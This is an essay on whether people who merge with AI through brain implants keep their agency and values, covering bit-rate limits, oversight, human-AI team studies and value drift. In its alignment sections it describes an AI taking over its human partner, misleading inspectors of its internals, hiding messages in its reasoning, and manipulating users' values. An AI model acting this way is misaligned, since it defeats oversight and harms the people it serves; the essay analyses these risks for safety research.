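If good implants arrive in time and millions of healthy people use them, whether those people keep their agency will depend on how the brain and the AI divide the work of deciding. For example, the head of a regional water board might have an AI that can read from and write to her brain. In a dry summer, she has to cut somebody's supply within a few days.

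### One decision from start to finish

A water manager who has merged with an AI can't decide what to do about a problem until one of them notices it. The AI watches thousands of gauges and she watches none, so she learns that the main reservoir is low only when the AI brings it to her mind. The gauges also show that the wells in one village are turning salty, but the AI ranks this as minor, so she never thinks about it. The AI decides what she notices, unless she has told it what to look for or regularly checks for herself.

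The AI then narrows her options to three: ration households, cut irrigation to farms, or buy water from the next region. Ending a bottling plant's contract would also work, but the AI leaves it out because of the legal costs. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one plan out of 1,000 takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, while picking one out of three takes about 1.6. By narrowing 1,000 plans to three, the AI has settled roughly 8 of the 10 bits before she starts choosing. She may have lost nothing by this. If the AI dropped the other 997 plans because she would have rejected them, it saved her a week of tedious work.

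The AI next predicts that cutting irrigation would bankrupt forty farms, while rationing would only annoy people. She cannot check this forecast because the model behind it draws on a century of weather records. If she cares about the farmers, the forecast leaves her little choice, and any mistake in it will carry through to the outcome.

Even the choice itself may not be safely human, because a good implant could detect that she is leaning towards rationing before she has decided. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, distinguishes brain signals that let a device predict what someone will do from messages that the person has selected, recognized as their own and authorized. People prepare actions and then cancel them, and a word active in the brain may be only one of several candidates. If the AI acts on her leaning, it saves a few seconds but takes away her chance to change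 her mind.

Once she has chosen rationing, the AI works out which streets lose water on which nights, writes to the residents and closes the valves. This involves thousands of small decisions, and she sees almost none of them.

People can approve plans they had no part in shaping, so her signature doesn't show that she controlled this one. A better test is whether the outcome would have differed, in the direction she wanted, had her considered wishes differed, meaning the wishes she would hold after thinking the matter over with accurate information. Suppose she had cared most about small villages. If the AI would still have passed over the salty wells and offered the same three options, she would have signed the same plan, and her signature was a formality. She can also control a valve schedule she has never read, if the AI keeps water running near the hospitals because it knows she would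 insist on it. This kind of control comes in degrees, and the test takes her wishes as given, although an AI in constant touch with her brain might change them.

An experiment shows how an AI can add to control in this sense. UCLA's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* describes a system that reads brain signals without surgery, while an AI with a camera infers what the user is trying to do and helps guide a cursor or a robotic arm. A paralysed participant used the arm to finish a block-positioning task in about six and a half minutes with the AI's help, and could not finish it without that help. The AI supplied much of the skill, but he presumably could have chosen to send a block elsewhere, so he had more control than before. He might have found it harder to knock the blocks over on purpose, since an AI built to help place them could easily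 mistake that intention for a decoding error.

### How little time the brain can have

Moving blocks is slow, whereas Buterin wants merged humans to compete with minds a thousand times faster. As an illustration, if the water manager spends 5 seconds exchanging information with her AI and 10 seconds thinking, each round takes 15 seconds. An implant that cuts the exchange to a few milliseconds still leaves the 10 seconds of thought, so she works only about 1.5 times as fast.

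The general rule is one that computer engineers call Amdahl's law. Let f be the share of a job that must pass through the brain, and let the AI do the rest k times faster than a person could. The hybrid then works faster than the unaided person by a factor of

S = 1 ÷ (f + (1 − f)/k).

With an AI 1,000 times faster than a person and 1% of the work passing through the brain, S is about 91. A job that would take her 100 hours alone now takes about an hour and six minutes, and the AI is idle for an hour of that while she does her part. The AI by itself would need six minutes. A faster AI would help little, because even an infinitely fast one would leave the hybrid at 100 times human speed. To come within 10% of the AI's own speed, the hybrid must reduce the brain's share to about 1 part in 9,000, or 40 seconds of the hundred-hour job.

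An AI need not wait while she thinks, though. It could guess her answer, carry on, and go back if she disagrees, much as computer processors guess which way a program will branch. This would recover most of the lost time when the guesses are good and the steps can be reversed. But water sent down the wrong pipe can't be put back, and a person may find it harder to refuse a nearly finished plan than one she hears about at the start.

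Uploading would escape the calculation altogether if the uploaded mind ran as fast as the AI. An implant would not.

### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, used measurements from nearly a century of research to estimate the information rate of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second. They count only differences that matter to the task. An expert typist, for example, produces 120 words a minute, or 2 a second. At five characters per word, and about 1 bit per character because English is so predictable, this comes to 2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second. Differences in how hard the typist strikes the keys don't count because they don't change the text.

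Finger speed does not seem to limit how fast people process information. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so memorizing one means taking in about 65 bits. One record holder did this in roughly 5.5 seconds, a rate of about 12 bits per second for the inspection alone. A champion who memorized a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds reached about 18 bits per second. The senses gather around a billion bits per second, about a hundred million times more than people act on.

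Zheng and Meister apply this to Musk, who has complained that fingers are too slow for communicating with a computer. They call his belief that his inner life is much faster "the Musk illusion" and predict that, with a Neuralink implant, his brain would still communicate at about 10 bits per second. They suggest he could just use a telephone. Neuralink's best users have so far reached 8 to 10 bits per second with a cursor, which fits the prediction but doesn't confirm it, because the device may be what limits them. Implants with many more electrodes will allow a better test, and the prediction will have failed if users then reach 100 bits per second.

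The figure of 10 bits per second depends on what one counts. *What Needs to be Known* (2025), a comparison of human speech with animal communication, cites one estimate of 39 bits per second for the sounds of speech and another of about 13 for the words. Zheng and Meister's own table lists 28 to 45 for reading and 30 to 50 for recognizing objects. Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, an essay published by the implant maker Paradromics, accepts that behaviour seems to stay below 50 bits per second. He would have commercial reasons to want a higher limit, so his agreement carries some weight. A person working at 50 bits per second would be little better able to keep up with a machine a thousand times faster than a person working at 10.

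Others object that the estimate leaves out too much. Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) reports that Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist there, found the case for conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that unconscious activities such as walking might have much higher rates. He may well be right, but those higher rates wouldn't help the water manager. Jiang points out that turning one face of a Rubik's cube takes many fine adjustments by fingers, muscles and eyes, all to carry out a single decision. Those adjustments are fast, but they aren't choices, and control over the future depends on choices.

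Paradromics argues in another essay that laboratory tasks such as telling cats from dogs capture only one bit of a much richer experience, since the viewer also sees the breed, the background and the light. This is right about experience, but a person steering an AI has to turn that experience into instructions, and the low bit rates come from that step.

One objection to the evidence remains open. Jiang notes that all the measurements come from people using natural bodies, so they cannot rule out a faster stream of plans inside the brain that an implant might one day tap. He doubts that such a stream exists. Mammal brains have grown several thousandfold over evolution while their rhythms have kept nearly the same timing, possibly because muscles set the pace and the brain had to match it. If so, thought much faster than bodily action would need a kind of timing the brain never evolved. He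 offers this as an intuition, and nobody has tested it with an implant. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering could get past the limit, but added that nobody knows why it exists. In the same article, Meister called people's inability to think a thousand thoughts in parallel a deep mystery, and while the cause is unknown, it is hard to be sure that the limit is permanent.

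In June 2026, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon remarked that the brain is the wrong substrate, or material, for this purpose. The remark alone doesn't establish this, and people who build AI for a living may be quick to believe it, but the numbers support it for any hybrid in which the brain has to take part in every step.

### Steering by goals and vetoes

A merged human may not have to make every decision. The owner of a shipping company decides what the company is for, hires captains to plot the ships' courses, and steps in when something goes badly wrong. Economists call someone in her position a principal, and a merged human could be the AI's principal in the same way, setting its goals and occasionally vetoing its plans.

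By the test of considered wishes, a principal can have nearly complete control while doing very little. At ten bits a second, a person conveys 576,000 bits over a 16-hour waking day. That is about 115,000 words at the typist's rate of about five bits a word, or the length of a long novel. This is far too little to approve every step of an AI that thinks a thousand times faster, but plenty to tell it what the person wants. Vetoes require even less information. Someone who approves 99 plans out of 100 conveys only about 0.08 bits per plan, yet the one refusal may save the village, and an AI that expects a refusal will not propose the plan in the first place.

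This is the best answer to the calculation about speed, but it holds only if the AI carries out her goals as she meant them and tells her about whatever she would want to veto, including the salty wells. An owner who depends on a cleverer agent for all her information is in a position close to that of Buterin's eight-year-old with a slave. Her veto also has to arrive before the damage is done, which is hard when the AI can do the equivalent of eleven months of uninterrupted thought while she sleeps for eight hours.

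If the AI does meet these conditions, she hardly needs an implant, because she can state her goals by typing or speaking. Zheng and Meister make this point about paralysed people who can talk, who need only say "Siri: sip beer" to get a drink from a robot that predicts their likely requests. So if the brain takes part in every step, it slows the hybrid down too much to compete, and if it only sets goals and vetoes plans, ordinary tools would serve nearly as well. An implant would still help in intermediate cases, where a person reviews many plans a day and each takes seconds to explain. The range of such cases may be wide while AIs are only somewhat faster than people, but it narrows as AIs speed up.

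### What happens when people and AI work together now

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, that compared people working with AI, people alone and AI alone. None of the experiments needed an implant. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations. Working together helped when the human was better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding the human made the results worse by about half a standard deviation. Teams lost most when deciding something, such as whether an image was fake, and seemed to do better at creating things, though few of the experiments looked at that.

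The AI systems in those experiments are now old, but the pattern has recurred with later ones. In a trial published in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford asked nearly 1,300 members of the public to work out what was wrong in medical scenarios. Chatbots working alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people left to search as they liked. Users left out symptoms that mattered and often failed to pick the right suggestion out of the conversation. A faster link would not obviously have helped them, because they didn't know which symptoms were worth mentioning, but an AI that could read more of what they felt might have helped.

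Results at work have been better. In a 2025 experiment with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that individuals with AI developed product ideas about as good as those of pairs without it. They did not test the AI alone, so the experiment cannot show how much the human added.

People are also poor judges of what the AI is adding. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organization that measures AI abilities, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR's follow-up in early 2026 suggested that newer tools do save time, though METR considered the estimate unreliable because many programmers avoided submitting tasks they might have to do without AI. A person who cannot tell whether the AI is helping will find it hard to know when to step in.

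Not all of these losses are losses of agency. When a team does worse than its AI would have done alone, the human probably changed the outcome. The people in those experiments kept control and used it badly. They could have improved the result by always agreeing with the AI, but then they would have contributed only formal approval.

Chess players have gone further in sharing decisions with machines than people in any other activity. In 2005, two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online tournament open to any combination of people and computers, beating grandmasters who also had computers. They were good at deciding which program to trust in which position. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, took this as proof that a weak player with a machine and a good method could beat a strong machine alone. Programs have since become so strong that a human partner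 adds little or nothing at normal playing speeds. In correspondence chess, where players may use computers and have days for a move, the best players now draw nearly all their games.

Humans could therefore still help machines win at chess for perhaps a decade or two after machines overtook the world champion. But the goal in chess is fixed, so the game doesn't need a principal to choose it. No engine can work out from the rules whether the water manager should give more weight to farms or villages. If humans keep a lasting role in decisions, it will more likely be in choosing the goals than in finding the best way to reach them.

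### Whether human feedback makes AI safer

Buterin expects human feedback at each step to help align AI with what people actually want. Whether he is right depends partly on what the brain-computer interface is for.

Robert Long (2021), in *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment*, distinguishes three uses of these devices. In enhancement, the device makes people smarter, including those who work on AI safety. In a merge, human and AI become one in some radical sense. Long quotes Musk's hope that with a widespread merge nobody would have to fear "some evil dictator AI because we are the AI collectively". Long finds it unclear what a merge would involve, and says the idea is unpopular among people who work on AI safety. In what he calls alignment aid, developers use brain recordings to train AI better.

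Alignment aid is the most modest of the three and the easiest to try. It needs only devices that read brain activity, and Long thinks devices outside the skull might be enough. Today a person who rates an AI's answers typically gives a thumbs up or a number. A brain recording could carry a more detailed reaction, and one reader of Long's post suggested that it might separately score how funny, embarrassing or gross an answer is. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* lists a related proposal to label a large collection of brain recordings with the values they express and train a model on it. Long admits that all these ideas are sketchy. Heart rate, pupil size and facial expressions might supply some of the same information more cheaply, and he had found nobody in AI safety using even those.

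Alignment aid could get around the limit of 10 bits per second because it uses reactions that people never put into words. But the AI would also learn from signals nobody had authorized, such as a flash of disgust at a stranger that the person may be ashamed of a moment later. An AI trained on such flashes would follow people's reactions when it should follow their considered wishes.

niplav, who claims no expertise in neuroscience or AI alignment, criticizes the idea of merging with AI in the 2021 essay *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*. niplav could find no clear account of what merging means and thinks most versions amount to faster interaction. A person at a keyboard can already give an AI feedback, inspect its workings and correct it. A brain-computer interface would only speed this up, which doesn't help for long if the AI keeps improving. And if no kind of supervision makes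 the AI safe, faster supervision won't either.

Instrumental convergence implies that an unaligned AI has a reason to get rid of the human in the hybrid. With write access to the brain, it might take the person over. Humans have long practice in resisting other humans' attempts to manipulate them through speech, but nothing has prepared them for interference with their neurons. Read-only devices would avoid this, but they would teach the AI a good deal about human psychology. Even then, an AI could arrange its own internals to mislead a person inspecting them, for instance by showing signs that it was suffering and should be let out. niplav concludes that merging can help only if the AI is already aligned, in which case the alignment problem has been solved some other way.

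This argument assumes that the AI is a maximizer, which pursues a goal as far as it can. An AI that only answers questions or carries out short tasks may have no plan for its human to obstruct. This gives Buterin his best defence, because he wants developers to put people in charge of planning from the start, so that the AI never learns to make long-range plans of its own. niplav describes such a design, in which humans with BCIs do the long-term planning and the AI handles only the short term. Long-term plans are few and change slowly, so a brain working at 10 bits per second could perhaps keep up with them. The design requires an AI that is not yet dangerous, though not necessarily an aligned one, and it requires developers who are willing to leave out an ability that their rivals may be adding, which depends on competition rather than engineering.

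A BCI could also help a supervisor spot trouble sooner. According to niplav, someone with a direct link might follow an AI's reasoning in real time and notice when it hides messages in its own thoughts. People might also hold 11 items in mind at once instead of about 7, or send each other whole mental models without having to explain them. In the talk *Scoping Brain-Computer Interfaces for AI Safety*, Tom Burns considers whether BCIs could, within five years, give humans real-time oversight of advanced AI and let them intervene faster. The talk sets out a research plan and is not yet evidence that the method works. A human who can follow the AI only at human speed would see a small sample of its reasoning, though random checks can deter cheating, as they do in tax inspections. After weighing both sides, niplav raised an estimate of the value of BCI research for alignment by a factor of about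 1.5, without much confidence in the number, and still thought other approaches were more promising.

### Whether the AI is part of the person

All of this treats the human and the AI as two parties, which a defender of merging may reject. If the AI is part of the water manager's mind, then its decisions are hers. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that minds can include things outside the head. They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. To visit a museum, he looks up the address, while a woman named Inga recalls it from memory. Clark and Chalmers think the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it holds his beliefs as truly as her brain holds hers. They point out that he always has it with him, consults it easily, trusts it without hesitation and accepted what it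 says when he wrote it down.

An AI implant could meet the first three conditions better than any notebook, and it might even feel like the user's own thinking. niplav quotes the writer Tim Urban's account of Musk's idea, in which a person whose AI finds an answer will think "Aha! I got it", just as a hungry person doesn't attribute their hunger to their limbic system, a part of the brain involved in appetite and emotion. The comparison has some force, because unconscious parts of the brain determine much of what people notice, expect and do, and nobody thinks this deprives them of agency. For example, if the water manager's own brain had overlooked the village, people would say that she had overlooked it.

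But as niplav replies, the limbic system isn't a more intelligent planner whose goals differ from those of the rest of the brain. Otto's notebook isn't one either. It contains what he wrote in it, and he accepted each entry at the time. An AI produces forecasts and plans that its user has never seen, so the outputs that matter most fail the fourth condition. Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether that condition was necessary. Without it, a person's mind could include sources they trust completely but have never had reason to trust.

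The extended mind thesis also gives no special support to implants. If a thing's role matters and its location doesn't, a phone that someone always carries and relies on might also qualify as part of their mind. And even if an AI is part of someone's mind, the decisions of that larger mind might not reflect what the person cares about. Suppose someone changed the address in Otto's notebook overnight. The next morning he would confidently set out for the museum and arrive at a car park. Even if the notebook was part of his mind, nobody would say he had decided to go there.

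## How augmentation could change a person's values

Altering Otto's notebook sent him to the wrong place, but he still wanted to see the museum. An implant that can write to the brain might also change what its owner wants. The test of control at the water board would not detect that change, because it takes the manager's wishes as given. If her AI first made her stop caring about villages, she could still pass the test every day. She would be alive and in charge, but she would have lost the concern for others that Buterin gives as his reason for wanting humans in charge.

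### Telling growth from drift

People's values change without any implant, often for the better, so change by itself is not a loss. Value drift is a change in what someone ultimately cares about that their earlier self did not choose and might reject. One way to distinguish it from growth is to ask whether the person, fully informed, would endorse the change both before and after it. A man who gives up hunting after learning how much the animals suffer passes this test if the same facts would have moved him when he was younger. If a pill makes him find his mother's company dull and he stops visiting her, that change fails the test, even if he never misses her.

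A person must approve a change in their values both before and after augmentation, because each self is a poor judge alone. The earlier self may not know enough to judge the change. The later self will nearly always approve if the change is deep enough to alter the standards they judge it by.

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that the earlier self sometimes cannot know enough to judge a change in advance. She imagines someone who has the chance to become a vampire. Every vampire this person asks is delighted with the life, but judges it by a vampire's tastes. The person can't find out what being a vampire is like without becoming one, and becoming one would change the preferences they are trying to consult. Paul thinks having a first child is a real choice of this kind. Facts and forecasts don't remove the problem, because the person still lacks the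 experience itself. She suggests that people facing such a choice ask whether they want to discover who they would become.

That advice suits a choice about one's own life better than a choice that might leave other people with an indifferent neighbour. Paul's objection is also weaker for values than for enjoyment. A person can reject becoming indifferent to a drowning child without knowing how that indifference feels. The objection is strongest when the later self claims to understand something that only a larger mind can, such as a moral reason no ordinary human could follow. The earlier self cannot assess that claim, so the test gives no answer.

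### Stimulation that changes mood and drive

Surgeons have used implants to alter activity in human brains for decades, though crudely. In deep brain stimulation (DBS), they place electrodes deep in the brain and wire them to a pacemaker-like device that sends electrical pulses. Most patients have Parkinson's disease, and the pulses ease their tremor and stiffness. Wilt, Merner and colleagues explain in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?* (2021) that the brain's movement circuits run beside circuits for emotion and motivation, so current meant for movement circuits can spread to the others.

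Brain stimulation that lifts a depression may bring back concerns the person always had, and the person would presumably welcome that both before and after treatment. Stimulation can also create a new motive. In 2014, Mariska Mantione and colleagues described a Dutch man who developed a passion for Johnny Cash's music while doctors were stimulating his brain to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder. The passion faded whenever the stimulator ran down. His new taste was harmless, but he had not chosen it or reasoned his way to it, and stimulation could presumably change his sense of what he owed his friends in the same way.

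An older case, reported by Albert Leentjens and colleagues in 2004, is harder to classify. A stimulator relieved a 62-year-old man's severe Parkinson's disease but made him manic, and his doctors found no setting that relieved the disease without causing mania. With the device off, he was bedridden but of sound mind, and in that state he chose to have it on and to live in a psychiatric hospital. He wanted the stimulation whether the device was on or off, so he seems to pass the test for growth, although hardly anyone would call mania growth. He had accepted the mania in order to be able to move. People may face similar choices with merging if an implant that makes them quicker also makes them colder, and their consent to the implant will not show that they endorse all of its effects.

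Researchers disagree about how often deep brain stimulation changes personality. Frédéric Gilbert and colleagues argued in 2018 that ethicists had inflated thin evidence into a "bubble" of claims that it does. Kubu, Ford and colleagues replied in *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams* that the debate must take into account Parkinson's disease itself, which damages brain regions involved in motivation, inhibition and judgement. Medication is another factor, because some Parkinson's drugs make patients impulsive and doctors usually reduce them after surgery. When Wilt and colleagues reviewed the research, they found no change or conflicting results for most traits, and concluded that there was very little evidence of any trait changing. But only one of the trials randomly assigned patients, and most were too small to detect anything except a strong effect. In a few interview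 studies, some patients felt estranged from themselves after the operation and others felt more like themselves.

In the most relevant study, *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024) asked people with Parkinson's before surgery which three personal characteristics they most feared losing. Many named traits such as humour, optimism or sociability. The patient and a care partner, usually a spouse, rated how strongly the patient showed each one before the operation and again 6 and 12 months after it. By their own ratings, 23 of the 49 patients who finished the study showed clearly more of something they valued after six months, and four showed clearly less. By their partners' ratings, the numbers were 21 and four. The study had no comparison group, so relief at a successful operation might have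 raised the ratings, although the patients whose movement improved most did not report the largest gains.

A Swedish and Danish study had gloomier results. In *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025) asked 17 patients and their close relatives how the patients' personalities had changed, typically four years after stimulation began. Twelve patients said they had become less outgoing, and 14 relatives saw more anxiety and emotional instability. Eight patients thought they had become more agreeable, while seven relatives (four, according to the paper's abstract) thought the patients had become less so. The scoring exaggerates how common change was, because any net shift counted, so a single changed answer out of eight could make a patient "less outgoing". Four years of worsening disease could also have caused these changes without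 stimulation.

*Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* (2015) followed 40 patients for three months. Their persistence scores fell, and their relatives reported that they acted with less forethought. *Effects of deep brain stimulation on personality and executive function* (2025), however, found no significant difference in personality between patients with stimulators and patients on drugs alone, although both groups differed from healthy people. That comparison supports Kubu's view that the disease accounts for much of the change. The review *Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders* (2025) also concludes that personality changes after DBS are unusual, and typically mild and temporary.

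Deep brain stimulation (DBS) seems to leave most patients' characters unchanged and to alter a minority, sometimes badly. This offers only limited reassurance about merging with AI, because surgeons treating Parkinson's try to avoid the circuits for emotion and motivation. A device built to write ideas or moods into the brain would have to target those circuits, using many more electrodes, in people with no illness to relieve. Personality is also only loosely connected to values. A shy person and an outgoing one can care equally about strangers, and no trial has measured whether patients' moral commitments changed.

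In *Simulating "Neural Integration" of Human and AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, MIT Media Lab researchers simulated merging by using a language model in place of the human brain. A second program, the "AI-Symbiont", reads the model's internal activity and pushes it in chosen directions. Pushes that suited the task improved the model's performance, but badly matched pushes worsened it by more. The researchers take this as a sign that the risks of stimulation may exceed its benefits. The result is unsurprising, because a network already trained to do well has more to lose than to gain from interference. Brains may also respond differently from language models. The simulation measured performance, not values, so it is relevant here only as a warning about how easily such pushes could go wrong.

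### Learning from an AI that frames the options

An AI can influence what people care about without any access to their brains, by choosing what they read and hear, as good teachers do. The resulting change is growth rather than drift if the person would keep their new view after learning everything the AI left out.

Writing assistants can shift people's opinions even when they suggest only a few words at a time. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. People who wrote with an assistant set up to favour one side leaned towards that side, both in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

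Mor Naaman of Cornell, who worked on that study, later ran two more experiments with his team, described in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. The 2,582 participants wrote short essays on questions such as the death penalty and votes for felons, and some received biased AI suggestions for completing their sentences. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that those who received suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position, on a scale from 1 to 5, than people who wrote alone. Even those who accepted none of the suggestions moved closer. About three quarters of the people with AI support called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, and an earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, notes that most participants were unaware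 of the bias or its effect. Naaman told Scientific American that his team had warned people before and after, and "nothing helped". The team surveyed participants right after they wrote, so these experiments can't show how long the new opinions lasted.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues), released in June 2026 and since extended, covers a longer period. It compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The people being persuaded rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after. AI moved them 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters included four world champions, chose the topics and had about eight paid hours to prepare. The debaters still trailed by 4.1 points after two more four-hour sessions with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their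 place.

The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. Without these limits, it averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for a debater, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when limited. The number of claims predicted persuasion well, whether or not the claims were true. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants felt their partner had lied. If people change their minds because of how many claims they hear, true or false, the change is unlikely to last once they have full information.

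Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. In a separate experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. So a single conversation, typically 14 minutes long, has little lasting effect. A merged person's conversation with her AI would never end, and the study did not test whether small lasting effects accumulate over repeated conversations. Its AI had also been told to persuade, and it argued about policies. People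 change their views on policies more easily than they stop caring about their children.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, looked for disempowerment in ordinary chatbot use. The study defines disempowerment as holding false beliefs, making value judgements that aren't authentically one's own, or acting against one's values. An AI model rated 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week of December 2025. Between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations contained severe cases of users handing their moral judgement to the chatbot. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle were much riskier, with about 8% showing at least moderate potential for one of the three kinds of harm. Some users had the chatbot label their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic",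 and ended relationships based on its verdicts.

These figures mostly describe potential harm. The researchers confirmed no case in which someone's value judgements had changed, but they could have detected one only if the user recognized the change and said so in the same conversation. Some people who had sent messages written by the chatbot did come back and express regret, saying things like "it wasn't me". In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with more potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that used such ratings to improve its product could unintentionally make this problem worse.

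These people had no implants. They were reading words on a screen, so the words reached them only as fast as they could read, and they could close the window. An implant would remove some of those protections, though no one knows how much they matter.

### New abilities that make old concerns seem small

A person's values might also change because she can do more. Suppose an upgrade lets the water manager think about the whole river basin at once, including a century of rainfall and two million people. She may realize that she has always favoured one village because her sister lives there, and stop. Her earlier self would be embarrassed but would probably agree, so this is growth. But she may also stop paying attention to a village of 300 because it is such a small part of the basin. Her earlier self would be horrified, since she has learned nothing that makes the people there matter less.

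In a 2015 survey of the risks from advanced AI, Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy thought that an extension built on the same architecture as the brain, and joined to it gradually, might leave a person roughly human-like with their original values, but that connecting the brain to programs that work very differently could substantially change how the brain works. They added that even smaller differences might lead people to adopt "cyborg values", citing a 2003 paper by Kevin Warwick, an engineer who had electrodes implanted in a nerve of his own arm. By this reasoning, an implant's design and how quickly it is introduced matter as much as how powerful it is. Sotala and Yampolskiy presented these ideas as speculation, and no one has yet had an extension of either kind.

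Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, gave a more general reason for concern in "Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety" (2018). Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they learned from, and he argued that human values probably have the same weakness. People acquired their moral reactions in small groups with modest powers. An AI that is sincerely trying to help could give them so much power so quickly that those reactions produce more or less random answers. While looking for what people like best, it could also find options they cannot resist, or arguments that are wrong but extremely convincing. Dai also worried about AIs that corrupt people's values deliberately. He expected this to be easier to do than to prevent, because a manipulator can measure its success, while a defender has to distinguish manipulation from honest argument.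 The persuasion experiments support part of this, since their participants could not tell true claims from false ones.

Wei Dai's argument applies to any world with powerful AI, whether or not people merge with it, so it isn't alone a reason to avoid merging. Merging would worsen some of the dangers he describes, because it gives people new powers quickly and gives the AI more direct access to their motives. It might reduce others, if smarter people are harder to fool.

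A defender of merging could answer that growing up also changes what people care about. A four-year-old would be appalled to learn that she will one day give away her stuffed rabbit, yet nobody thinks growing up has corrupted her. A merged person's loss of interest in small villages may be similar. But a decent adult who no longer cares about stuffed rabbits still helps a crying child look for one. If merged people had outgrown the villagers' concerns in the same way, they would still help with them for the villagers' sake.

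### Editing oneself on purpose

Someone with enough control over their own brain could decide what to care about. Some patients already come close to this. People who receive deep brain stimulation (DBS) for severe OCD want to be rid of a fear they regard as alien. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* argues that a change of personality may be part of their recovery, because it lets them act more in line with their own desires. The title of an interview study of 18 such patients, *Becoming more oneself?*, sums up the question. When a person disowns a motive before treatment and doesn't miss it afterwards, their earlier and later selves agree about the change.

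The merged townspeople who dulled their distress about strangers also chose their edit, and they presumably felt better afterwards. The edit still fails the test if they would have refused it after being shown how little a flood in the next valley would later trouble them. A voluntary edit can be drift when the person sees the benefit but misses the harm. Guilt, grief and worry about others are especially vulnerable to such edits because they are unpleasant and much of their benefit goes to other people.

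### Why agreeing to each step is not enough

Few people would accept a large change to their values all at once, but they might accept it in small steps. In "Schelling Fences on Slippery Slopes" (2012), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagined that someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% more willing to murder. Gandhi might accept, since he could do much good with the money. But he would then mind murder slightly less when considering a second pill, and far less by the fiftieth. He could consent to every pill and still end up with values he would never have agreed to at the start.

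Losses of values that each seem minor could add up over many upgrades. If each of 100 upgrades kept 99% of a person's remaining values, about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) would be left at the end. This calculation is only illustrative, because it assumes that values can be measured in amounts, that every upgrade removes the same proportion, and that lost values never return. If each upgrade also restored 1% of everything lost so far, about 57% would remain after 100. Losses of the same size could also differ in importance, since 1% of a person's values might be a minor preference or the whole of their honesty.

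It also matters whether the changes point the same way. Suppose each upgrade shifts a person's values by 0.01, on a scale where 1 is the distance from caring about strangers to not caring at all. If the shifts are random and independent, they mostly cancel out, and after 100 upgrades the person has typically moved √100 × 0.01 = 0.1. If they all point toward not caring, the total is 100 × 0.01 = 1, and the person no longer cares about strangers. Real shifts would probably combine an average push of m in one direction with random scatter of size s. After n upgrades, the push adds up to nm and the scatter typically adds up to s√n, so the push is larger once n exceeds (s/m)². If s is 0.01 and m is 0.001, the two are equal after 100 upgrades. After 1,000, which is less than three years of daily software updates, the push has moved the person the full distance of 1, while the scatter has added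 only about 0.3.

A small, steady push on a person's values would be nearly impossible to notice in any single update. The augmentation's maker might cause it by following users' ratings or by deliberately steering users, and competition might reward people who care about fewer things. To catch the drift, a person would have to compare each proposed version of herself with the one she started from. In ordinary consent, she compares it only with last month's version, so she sees only the latest change.

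### Whether such change is a loss

Human values have always changed. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who said the law should recognize same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 70% in 2021. Two hundred years ago, many educated people defended slavery. Few people today regard these changes as drift, though some who lived before them would have. A defender of merging can argue that the results would have been terrible if past generations had made their values permanent, and that people today have no better claim to make theirs permanent.

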